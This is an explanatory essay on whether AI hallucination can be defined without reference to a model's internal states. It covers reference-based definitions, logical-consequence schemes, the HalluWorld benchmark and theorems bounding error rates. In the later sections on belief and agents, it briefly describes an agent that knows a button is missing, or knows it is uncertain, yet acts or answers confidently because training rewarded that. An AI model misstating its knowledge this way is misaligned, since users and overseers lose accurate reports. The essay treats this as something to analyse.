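# Whether AI hallucination can be defined without reference to the model's internal states

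## What the question asks and the background it needs

An AI hallucination is, roughly, a false or unsupported statement that a system presents as correct. The term applies mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and covers invented court cases, nonexistent books and wrong answers to simple questions. Most definitions are based on comparing the model's text with something it should have agreed with. Researchers disagree about whether that comparison is enough, or whether a definition must also mention how the model produced the text.

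*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case. A user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami did. The winner was Jon Fosse. Almost anyone would call the answer a hallucination, but it is harder to say what makes it one. Suppose three models give this same answer. The first model's training text ends before the announcement and contains a lot of speculation about Murakami. The second model's training text includes a web page that wrongly reported his victory. The third model names Fosse whenever the question is worded a little differently. If a hallucination is just a false output, all three hallucinated. If it is a particular way of going wrong, such as filling a gap with something plausible, then maybe only the first did, while the second repeated someone else's mistake and the third failed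 to give an answer it had available. A fourth model might write "Jon Fosse" by what amounts to a lucky guess, and on some accounts that true answer has the same defect as the first model's false one.

This matters in practice because most people who judge a model's answers see only text. If the definition of hallucination includes the model's internal states, then a test that compares replies with an answer key measures falsehood, and hallucination only indirectly. Liu and colleagues ask what a developer has measured when it reports a 40% reduction in hallucinations and whether the improvement would carry over to another setting, both of which depend on the definition.

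### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Software splits the user's prompt into tokens and feeds them to a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations. The constants in those operations are the model's weights, which training sets in advance. The intermediate numbers that the network computes for a given prompt are its activations. At the end of the computation comes one score for every token on the list, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

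pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A decoding rule then picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The loop stops when the rule picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

The decoding rule determines how a model picks each token from its probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The winner was" and, at a temperature of 1, only three tokens have any real chance: "Haruki" with probability 0.5, "Jon" with 0.3 and "Annie" with 0.2. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "Haruki" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "Jon" about three times in ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises "Haruki" to about 0.66 and lowers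 "Jon" to about 0.24. Whether a particular reply is false can therefore depend on a random draw.

The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An early token therefore influences the ones that follow. Once the model has written "Haruki", "Murakami" is close to certain, and a phrase about his novels becomes likely. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the reply goes on to mention his themes of alienation and surrealism, a claim they mark as true. A single output can mix true and false claims, so we often need to judge individual claims rather than the whole reply.

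This loop includes no step for looking things up, unless the developer has connected the model to a search engine or the prompt already contains the relevant document. Developers set the weights by training the network, first to give high probability to the token that comes next in an enormous body of text, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. The same loop produces both true and false answers, so any difference in process between them must lie in the details of the computation or in what the training supplied.

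### Where a defining fact could lie

With these steps in view, there are five places to look for whatever makes the Murakami reply a hallucination.

| Place | What it is | In the Nobel example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The text the model produces in reply to one input, or the claims in that text | The sentence that names Murakami |
| Output distribution | The probabilities the model gives to all its possible replies to an input | How often the model names Murakami, Fosse or someone else over a hundred tries |
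| Internal state | The weights, and the activations computed from them while the model produces the output | Whether the activations carry Fosse's name, or some signal that the answer is missing |
| Training history | The data and procedure that produced the weights | Whether the training text reported the 2023 prize, and whether training rewarded guessing |
| Reference | Whatever one checks the output against: a source document, the facts or the training data | The official record of the prize |

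An output-based definition uses only the output and the reference. A process-based definition adds a condition on how the output was produced, or uses such a condition alone. The training data can be used in either kind of definition, because one can check a sentence against the data, as one would against an encyclopaedia, or ask how the data affected the model's weights.

A definition of hallucination can go beyond a single output without referring to internal states if it uses the model's output distribution, which is the probability the model gives to each possible reply. The internal state and decoding settings together determine this distribution, but two networks with quite different weights could in principle produce the same one. Anyone who can ask a model the same question many times can estimate the distribution without examining the model's internals.

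In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a definition of roughly this kind. They define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, where "confident" means only that the reply does not express uncertainty in words. They then repeat the question with different wordings, instructions and decoding settings. If any attempt produces the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". If none does and no reply expresses uncertainty, it is a "confabulation". Both count as hallucinations. If no attempt produces the right answer but at least one reply expresses uncertainty, the error is not a hallucination. The same Murakami sentence can therefore count as a hallucination or not, depending on what the model writes on other occasions.

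The labels are somewhat unstable, since a larger set of rewordings can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues accept this and call their labels diagnostics, not intrinsic properties of a model. In their tests, the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases. Across decoding settings, the labels for Llama models agreed 85% of the time, though the wording was identical only 34% of the time.

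### Defining, detecting and explaining

A pupil writes that 7 × 8 = 54. The answer is wrong because 7 × 8 is 56, and a teacher can establish this without knowing how the pupil arrived at 54. What makes an answer wrong is a matter of definition. A teacher with thirty exercise books to mark might instead look for signs of error, such as heavy crossing-out or a neighbour with a different result. This is detection, and it will miss some wrong answers and flag some right ones. A third task is explanation, which is working out how the pupil got 54. Perhaps the pupil mixed up 7 × 8 with 6 × 9. Knowing this may be very useful for teaching, but the answer is wrong whether or not anyone can explain it.

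Some faults in an exercise book, though, depend on where the answer came from. A copied answer can be correct, and although two identical pages are evidence of copying, they aren't what makes an answer copied. Much of the dispute over hallucination is about whether it resembles the wrong answer or the copied one.

The three tasks are easy to confuse. Suppose that a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as correctness from a model's activations, picks out false answers very reliably. That would be successful detection, but it would not show that hallucinating *is* having those activations, just as crossing out the pupil's answer is not what makes it wrong. A detector can also unintentionally track something other than what the definition covers. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent hallucination methods on two language models, the detectors flagged replies that expressed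 uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. If the definition of hallucination requires confidence, the replies they flagged more often were not hallucinations.

A definition of hallucination can also include an explanation of its cause. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucination to the transformer, the network design that most current language models use, and defines it as fluent but ungrounded text that arises because the model imitates contact with a world it cannot access. This explanation may well be right, but a model of this design has the same lack of access when it correctly answers "Jon Fosse", so the causal part of the definition cannot by itself separate the false answer from the true one. A defender could reply that it doesn't need to, because the true answer is also ungrounded, but then "hallucination" would no longer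 refer to a kind of error.

### How the word came to mean this

The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted between error and process before. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023) traces the English verb to the mid-1500s, when it meant to be mistaken. The medical sense, seeming to perceive something that is not there, came about a century later, when the physician Thomas Browne used the noun in 1646.

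Pearson (2024) shows in *Why "Hallucination"?* that the term has two separate histories in computing. The one in text processing goes back at least to John Tait's 1982 Cambridge dissertation, *Automatic summarising of English texts*. Tait described a "hallucination of matches" in FRUMP, an early text-parsing system, which found in a text whatever fitted its expectations "regardless of what the input text actually says". He objected both to the wrong analysis and to the lack of any sign that the program had run into difficulty, an early form of the concern with confident error that Kim and colleagues stress.

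In image processing, "hallucination" had no negative meaning. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, wanted a network that would clean up noisy fingerprints. He planned first to build a network that produced clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input, and then to modify it so that a real, noisy print would produce a similar but clean one. He called the first stage "hallucination". Random input contains no true fingerprint for the output to misrepresent, so the word can only have described a way of producing patterns.

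Baker and Kanade (1999), in *Hallucinating Faces*, used the term in a similar sense for an algorithm that enlarges small pictures of faces from surveillance cameras. For each point in the picture, the algorithm searches a collection of training faces for the one that looks most similar around that point at low resolution, and takes fine detail from it. The added pixels are "in effect, hallucinated". For the conference version (2000), they shrank photographs from 96 × 128 pixels to 24 × 32, had the algorithm restore them, and measured the distance from the originals. With around 5,000 training samples, it did at least as well as a standard interpolation method on nearly all of the 100 test faces, though it did worse overall on miscellaneous pictures, mostly of outdoor scenes. A hallucinated pixel could therefore be accurate. It counted as hallucinated because its detail came from other people's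 faces and not from the picture being enlarged.

In machine translation research, "hallucination" again came to mean a kind of failure. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) cites work from 2017 on fluent translations unrelated to the input, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which small changes to a sentence caused such translations. Research on summarisation then counted a passage in a summary as hallucinated if the source document did not support it, even if it happened to be true. This standard is faithfulness (agreement with a source the model received) rather than factuality (agreement with the facts).

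*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the definition that was usual by then: content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It justifies the word by a likeness to human hallucination, which it describes as an unreal perception that feels real. Hallucinated text similarly seems fluent and grounded when it is not. The likeness is loose, because a person who hallucinates has the misleading experience themselves, whereas with text the reader has it.

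With chatbots, researchers began to judge answers against facts about the world instead of a source text, since a user who asks a bare question supplies no source. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. The word also spread well beyond computer science. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for the decade to October 2023 and found no consistent meaning among the 333 definitions they collected. Hardly any definitions from other fields appeared before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

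Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Venkit and colleagues for the similar point that different settings have stressed different aspects of hallucination. Many papers do not define the word, and Kim and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that the share that do has fallen steadily since 2021. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed a small group of 24 first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

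### The main positions

Liu and colleagues hold that an output is a hallucination when at least one of its claims is false according to a reference the evaluator specifies. Others define hallucination as a departure from the training data, whether or not the data were right. A third group, which includes critics who prefer the term "bullshit", says the defect is an indifference to truth that underlies correct and incorrect answers alike. The remaining position makes hallucination depend on what the model knows or believes, so the same false sentence may be classified differently depending on whether the model that produced it knows the right answer.

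## Hallucination as a mismatch with a stated reference

Comparing an output with a reference requires less information about the model than any of the other approaches. Anyone who has both texts can apply the test, whether the output came from a commercial model with secret weights, an old rule-based program or a person. The test also leaves open what causes hallucination. If the definition required a particular internal cause, the finding that hallucinations have that cause would be partly true by definition, and false statements with other causes would not count as hallucinations.

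### Contradicted and unsupported claims

The approach took shape in research on summarisation, where the standard is faithfulness to the source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the document and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* instead defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article about COVID-19 vaccines never mentions China, a claim in the summary that China has started clinical trials is an extrinsic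 one.

These two definitions can classify the same error differently. One article in the 2020 study was about the politician Zac Goldsmith's bid to become mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues classed this as intrinsic because the summary recombined terms from the article. Under the survey's definition it looks extrinsic, because the article doesn't say whether Khan had been mayor. The 2020 wording hints at the model's process, since it describes models as "manipulating" the document's information or ignoring the document. But the annotators saw only an article and a one-sentence summary, so in practice they too were comparing texts.

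That study's results show how little the definition depends on what produced the text. Three annotators judged each of the summaries that four neural systems and BBC journalists had written for 500 BBC articles. They agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries, depending on the system, and in 77% of the journalists'. The journalists' summaries were the articles' introductory sentences, which often contain true details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Annotators then checked the systems' hallucinations against outside sources such as Wikipedia and found that more than 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were correct and did not check them.

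A definition that uses only the source article as its reference puts a reporter's background knowledge in the same class as a machine's invention, which a critic could say misses the point. Adding the facts as a second reference separates the two, because the journalist's extra detail agrees with the facts, while most of the systems' additions match neither the article nor the facts. Neither comparison requires examining the internal states of the journalist or the machine. Maynez and colleagues call content that is correct but missing from the document "factual hallucination", and they consider it acceptable if it makes for a better summary.

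The faithfulness standard has some odd results. The *Survey* counts a model as hallucinating when it reproduces someone's email address or phone number from its training data, because the source text did not contain that information. This may be a serious breach of privacy, but the model has accurately recalled a fact rather than made one up. A process-based definition would probably exclude this case.

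### Hallucination as a failure of logical consequence

Van Deemter (2024) argues in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* that the intrinsic and extrinsic categories are too coarse even for very simple tasks. His main example is a program that must express all the facts it receives from a database in a sentence. The facts are that x is a restaurant, that its food is Italian and that its price is low. For each possible output, he asks whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. In logic, B follows from A (written A ⊨ B) if B is true in every situation in which A is true. If neither follows from the other, he also asks whether the input rules out the output (input ⊨ ¬output).

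| Output | Input ⊨ output | Output ⊨ input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" | Yes | Yes | Well matched |
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | Yes | No | Too weak |
| "x is Italian or not" | Yes | No | Too weak, and true whatever x is |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | No | Yes | Too strong |
| "x is a veggie steak restaurant" | No | Yes | Too strong, and self-contradictory |
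| "x is a veggie restaurant" | No | No | Independent of the input |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | No | No | Contradicts the input |

The "veggie steak" sentence gets its "yes" on a technicality, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

The table separates cases that earlier schemes group together. Dušek and Kasner, whose 2020 scheme van Deemter discusses, call an output a hallucination if it does not follow from the input and an omission if the input does not follow from the output. Under this scheme, "veggie restaurant" and "affordable Norwegian restaurant" are both labeled as hallucinations and omissions, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the database. The intrinsic and extrinsic categories separate those two, but they group "veggie restaurant" with "affordable veggie Italian restaurant", which preserves everything in the database and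 adds one detail. Neither category covers omissions.

This scheme is about as purely output-based as possible. Van Deemter says that the system's architecture doesn't affect how one classifies its errors, though the task matters a great deal. He also sets aside whether the output is true in the real world. If the database is wrong and the restaurant does serve Norwegian food, the sentence saying so still contradicts its input.

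"Follows from" is less clear in English than in logic. If the input gives a temperature above 22°C, it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows. The data for a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" doesn't mention walls, so only a reader who recognises the metaphor will accept the phrase. The scheme also ignores subject matter. It puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same category as "x is a veggie restaurant" because both are logically independent of the restaurant facts.

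Borderline cases are common in practice. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a research competition on detecting hallucinations, five annotators judged whether a reference supported each output, and they were split on 29% to 32% of the items. Calò (2026), in *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, a dissertation that van Deemter co-supervised, applied a logic-based framework of this kind to real data-to-text tasks. Human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, while language models showed some promise as annotators. These results show that it is hard to count hallucinations reliably. They give little reason to bring in internal states, though, because we can't settle whether 23°C is warm by measuring a model's activations.

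The scheme applies in full only when the task is to express everything in the input. A summary should follow from its document, but the document shouldn't follow from the summary, because a summary leaves things out. Open questions cause more trouble because they provide hardly any input to express. Neither "Jon Fosse" nor "Haruki Murakami" follows from the question "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?", so the scheme would treat the true answer and the false one alike.

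Van Deemter considers counting all the training data as input, but such data tend to contradict each other. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so every output would follow from the input and nothing would be a hallucination. Avoiding this would take a paraconsistent logic, which does not allow that inference. Otherwise we have to ask whether the output is objectively true. He doubts that this question always has an objective answer, for example when the output is a political essay.

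He suggests that a logic of beliefs, desires and intentions might help. Suppose a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, and listeners conclude that there won't be one. If a hurricane then arrives, the forecast has misinformed them, even if every sentence in it was true. The beliefs belong to the listeners, so the analysis doesn't need the forecaster's internal states. The same kind of logic can describe lying, where the speaker's beliefs do matter.

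### A definition with the reference left open

Liu and colleagues handle the missing input by having the evaluator supply something else to check against. They call it a reference world model, W. It can be a document, a database, a simulator or a selection of facts about the real world, and it consists of possible states, possible histories (such as instructions and earlier actions) and rules about which combinations are allowed. For an input x, the definition uses four further components:

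- The view function V(W, x) picks out the part of that world that is available to the model.
- The conflict policy P settles which source wins when sources disagree.
- The set C(y) contains the claims that the output y makes to the user.
- The truth function T assigns each claim c the value true, false or unknown, given W and P.

Their Definition 2 then reads:

y hallucinates relative to (W, P) if and only if some claim c in C(y) has T(x, c) = false.

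This condition does not involve the model's weights or activations. Two systems that give the same reply to the same input get the same verdict, provided the evaluator uses the same reference and policy. The three models that named Murakami therefore all hallucinated, and the one that guessed "Jon Fosse" did not. The mathematical results on whether hallucination is avoidable also start from definitions that compare outputs with a standard.

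The conflict policy matters most when the model's sources disagree. In one example, a passage gave Sherlock Holmes's address, but the model replied that he is fictional and has no real address. If the evaluator is testing whether the model relies on supplied documents, and so lets the passage override outside knowledge, the claim about the address is false and the reply is a hallucination. If real-world facts override the passage, both claims are true and the reply is not a hallucination. The reply and the activations that produced it are the same under either policy.

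This is a strong argument against definitions that mention only internal states. Under such a definition, the Holmes reply would have to be classified the same way in both cases, so the result could not match the judgments of both the summarisation researcher and the question-answering researcher. The argument does not rule out a mixed definition, which would require both a false claim and a certain kind of process. It may also be unfair to judge a model by a policy it hasn't been given, because it can't follow that policy. Liu and colleagues recommend stating the policy to the model, which would make the two prompts, and perhaps the replies, different.

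Researchers often leave the reference unstated. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) reviewed 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations. Most judged faithfulness to the source text, and only seven checked outputs against external knowledge. The reviewers could not identify the reference in 11 cases, and five studies gave no definition of hallucination. A reported improvement means little without this information, because a model can become more faithful to documents while getting more facts wrong.

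Requiring evaluators to state the reference does not guarantee a good one. For open questions, Liu and colleagues expect W to be a limited, dated reference such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and they accept that this measures consistency with the snapshot rather than absolute truth. If the snapshot contains an error, a model that gives the correct answer counts as hallucinating. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, warn that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of the large, often crowd-sourced knowledge bases used for such checks. A company could even choose a reference that makes its product look good, though readers would at least be able to see that it had done so, because the definition requires the reference to be stated.

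Yang and colleagues also define hallucination by agreement with the input or with external knowledge, but they build a detector into the definition. A response is hallucinatory if a verifier gives it less than a threshold probability, ε, of agreeing with the reference. Raising ε therefore classifies more responses as hallucinations even though the responses and the facts stay the same. Definition 2 avoids this problem by defining hallucination by whether a claim is false and treating detection as a separate task.

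Liu and colleagues intend Definition 2 to cover all the earlier definitions, but it is less clear that it does. It counts only false claims as hallucinations, not unknown ones. In one of their examples, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, and adds that two million people live there. They mark the capital as false and the population as unknown. But extrinsic hallucinations are claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. To count them, the evaluator has to add a rule that anything the document omits is false, or treat every sentence of a summary as including the claim "this is in the document". Either would work, but extrinsic hallucinations would then count as hallucinations only because of the added convention.

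The treatment of uncertainty depends on similar choices. Liu and colleagues would not count "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true", and they exclude such vague hedges from their definition unless the model commits to something testable, like a 70% probability. Only the uncertainty that a model puts into words matters, so a model that flatly states a falsehood has hallucinated whether or not it shows internal signs of doubt.

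### The definition in use

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, turned the definition into a benchmark. They tested language models on more than 1,700 questions about small grid-based game worlds, chess positions and records of software work in a Linux terminal. Because the researchers know or can compute the full state of each world, they can score answers without human annotators or access to the model's internals.

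In some grid worlds, signposts or notice-boards contradict what the model can observe directly. The conflict policy ranks the model's own observations above the signs, so a model that repeats a misleading sign has hallucinated, even though it has accurately reported text from its input. Even strong models partly deferred to an unreliable signpost. Correct written rules could also lead to more false answers. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 gave false answers 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice-board and 28.4% without it.

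Controlling the view also gives an output-based way to deal with lucky guesses. Some questions concern things the model has had no chance to observe, such as the contents of an unvisited room, and the correct reply is that it can't determine the answer. A definite answer counts as a hallucination, presumably even if it happens to be correct. GPT-5.5 made this mistake on 0.1% of such questions in the grid worlds but on 23.1% in the terminal records, which are long and messy. Definition 2, read strictly, doesn't count a correct guess as a hallucination. To count it, one has to treat a definite answer as including the false claim that the evidence settles the matter.

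This works because the experimenters decide what information the model receives. For the Nobel question, the relevant evidence is what the model learned in training, which a user can't inspect. We can't tell from the reply "Jon Fosse" alone whether the model had good grounds for it.

### What happens to belief

The abstract of the paper that proposes the unified definition calls hallucination "inaccurate (internal) world modeling" that the user can observe. Taken literally, this means the model's internal picture of the world must be wrong and the error must show in the output. That would add a condition on the model to a definition that has so far looked entirely output-based.

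Two cases from the same paper count against the literal reading. Liu and colleagues say that a model with an excellent internal world model could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it has only partial information, so an inaccurate internal model isn't necessary for hallucination. They also describe a web-browsing agent whose internal model omits a "Submit" button that is on the page. If the agent replies that it is unsure how to complete the task, it has not hallucinated, though its internal model is wrong and the task fails. An inaccurate internal model therefore isn't sufficient either. The abstract is consistent with the second case, because the user never sees the error, but not with the first.

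They rely on the model's beliefs again when they separate hallucination from other failures. In a planning error, they say, the model has a basically correct picture of the world but chooses a bad action. In an incentive error, the model may "know" that it is uncertain, but training or prompting has led it to sound confident anyway. They reserve "hallucination" for cases where the model's picture is wrong. This conflicts with Definition 2, which counts any false claim as a hallucination, since incentive errors will often produce confident false claims.

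An example from Liu and colleagues shows how hard it is to make these distinctions from outputs. A user tells an agent to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the form's only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent writes that it will now click the Submit button, and issues a command to click an element called "submit-btn", which does not exist. They extract the claim that there is a Submit button, find it false and conclude that the agent hallucinated.

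At least three processes could have produced that output. The agent might represent the page as having a Submit button, which would be a false belief in their sense. It might represent both real buttons correctly but build its command from the wording of the instruction, in which case the fault is in how it selects actions. Or it might detect that the button is missing and issue the command anyway, because its training rewarded acting over reporting a problem. Under the belief-based categories, these are a hallucination, a planning error and an incentive error, respectively. Under Definition 2, all three are hallucinations, since they can hardly be distinguished from this output alone.

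A reference-based definition can also miss cases that the belief-based categories include. Suppose the agent clicks "Cancel" without comment. The button exists, so unless the evaluator infers a further claim from the click, the output contains no false claim and the error looks like bad planning. But if the agent mistook "Cancel" for the button that sends the payment, it had a false belief about the page, which counts as a hallucination under the belief-based categories.

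One could gather more outputs, for instance by asking the agent to list the buttons before it acts. If it lists "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" but then tries to click "Submit", it is less likely to have misread the page. However, the agent produces the list in a separate step, and its internal state then may differ from its state when it clicks.

The benchmark has the same difficulty with reasoning. Many of its questions ask what *would* happen, such as which tiles will be passable once a flood has spread or whether a certain chess move would give check. GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 48.3% of the chess questions without extended reasoning and to 0.3% with it. A person who got such a question wrong might have seen the board correctly and miscalculated. *HalluWorld* counts every such answer as a hallucination. This follows from Definition 2, but it fits poorly with the earlier paper's statement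 that not every wrong answer is a hallucination.

The best reply on behalf of Liu and colleagues is to drop the word "internal" and keep Definition 2. They provide most of what this needs. They write that hallucination concerns the "implied world" that an output assumes, and one can work out what a text implies by reading it. "The model believes there is a Submit button" then just means that its output commits it to there being one. They also propose that future tests of agents score three things separately: whether the claims about the environment are true, whether the action is valid and whether the task succeeds. Applied to the payment form, with some other things the agent might have done, this gives:

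| What the agent does | Claims about the page | Action | Payment made | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that it will click "Submit" and tries to | False | Invalid | No | Hallucination |
| Lists both buttons correctly, then clicks "Cancel" | True | Valid | No | Planning error |
| Reports that there is no "Submit" button and stops | True | None | No | Neither |
| Lists both buttons correctly, then clicks "Confirm Payment" | True | Valid | Yes | No error |

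Every entry in the table is based on the output, the page and the result. An agent can now hallucinate and make a planning error at the same time, because hallucination is a fault in what it claims and a planning error is a fault in what it does. Incentive errors have no row of their own because they are now treated as a possible cause of hallucination, not an alternative to it. For example, an agent might hallucinate because training taught it to act as though every button it is told to click exists.

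This makes the definition consistent, but it loses one of its advertised benefits, distinguishing true hallucinations from reward errors. A developer whose agent keeps clicking missing buttons has to decide whether to give it a clearer description of the page or change what training rewards. The three scores would be the same whichever change was needed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in *HalluWorld*: their questions measure the beliefs a model states, which may differ from its internal representations. To study those representations, they suggest causal tracing, which alters a model's activations to find out which of them affect its answer.

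## What can be proved about hallucination from outputs alone

A definition of hallucination that leaves out internal states can still support general laws that hold for models of any design, including those not yet built. Since 2024, several groups of computer scientists have proved theorems of this kind about how often models must hallucinate, whether any model can avoid it, and whether a program could detect it. None of the definitions behind these theorems mentions weights or activations. Some of the theorems mean less than the papers' titles suggest.

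### A lower bound on errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide the set X of all plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The proof works for any choice of E, so it could also be applied to spelling mistakes. In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose an abstract set of errors to sidestep disputes about the definition of hallucination. According to Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai defined hallucination in a lecture at MIT as "false information that a language model outputs".

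The bound concerns base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. A base model is represented by its output distribution, p̂, which gives a probability to every text in X. Its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

err = p̂(E)

The training text comes from another distribution, p, which contains no errors. Real training text contains many, but assuming there are none makes the result stronger because it rules out bad data as the cause.

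A model can avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting training documents at random. But both kinds of model approximate p poorly, so the proof has to show that errors come from approximating p well with limited data.

To do this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a text and has to label it valid or an error. Half of the test texts come from p, and the other half are random draws from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier if one adopts a simple rule: label x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise label it an error. If err_iiv is the share of test texts that this classifier gets wrong, then

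err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- The factor of 2 is there because valid texts are only half of the test. A model that cannot recognise any valid text fails half the test, but nearly everything it writes may be wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For true-or-false questions it is large and the bound is useless, so the paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice.
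- δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts that the rule labels valid. It is the gap between how often the model produces texts from A and how often they occur in p. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which means that the model's probabilities match actual frequencies.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must give that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects valid texts and δ is small, the model gives rejected texts about as much total probability as p does. At most |V| of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability must be on errors.

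A base model probably has a small δ, because training reduces cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to text that actually occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which this loss would change if one scaled the probabilities of all the texts in A up or down together. If δ were large, this simple rescaling would lower the loss, so training should already have done it.

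### Birthdays

The theorem has a version for questions, in which |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of errors. Suppose users ask a base model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays perfectly and has no information about the other 200. Each question has 364 errors and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". For simplicity, suppose that the text in p always gives the date.

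A well-calibrated model with no information about the 200 unknown people gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date for these people, including the right one. It makes no mistakes about the 800 known people and gets half of the test items about the other 200 wrong, so err_iiv is 10%. The model and p both put 80% of their probability on replies the classifier accepts, so δ is zero. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 20% − 2/364, or about 19.5%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

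Two other models with the same knowledge show what δ does:

| Reply about the 200 unknown people | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date at random | 20% | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Always "1 January" | 20% | 19.9% | None | About 19.9% |
| Always "I don't know" | 20% | 20% | None | 0 |

The bound drops below zero for the last two models, even though one is wrong about almost all of the 200 people and the other is never wrong. The theorem rules out a model that lacks the information, is well calibrated and still rarely makes errors.

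Nobody knows how many of the people users ask about are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the share of training examples that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text has ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's and one each about two people with short obituaries. If we remove one statement at random, there is a two in ten chance that it was the only one about that person. The chance that the next statement will be about someone new should be about the same.

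They call this share the singleton rate, sr. For N training examples about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of errors for any question, here 364. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%, so a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples the third term is about 90% and the bound is empty. The paper's shorthand, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations, ignores these corrections.

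The errors in the theorem come from people the model never saw. The theorem uses the singletons, which are the facts the model saw once, only to estimate how many such people there are. It allows a model to remember all the singletons. The paper describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data and guesses at random otherwise, and this model's error rate is close to the lower bound.

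Errors can also come from what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". Letter counts follow a rule, unlike arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the count right by spelling out the word. The general bound covers both the miscount and the invented birthday, despite their different causes, because both replies are in the error set E.

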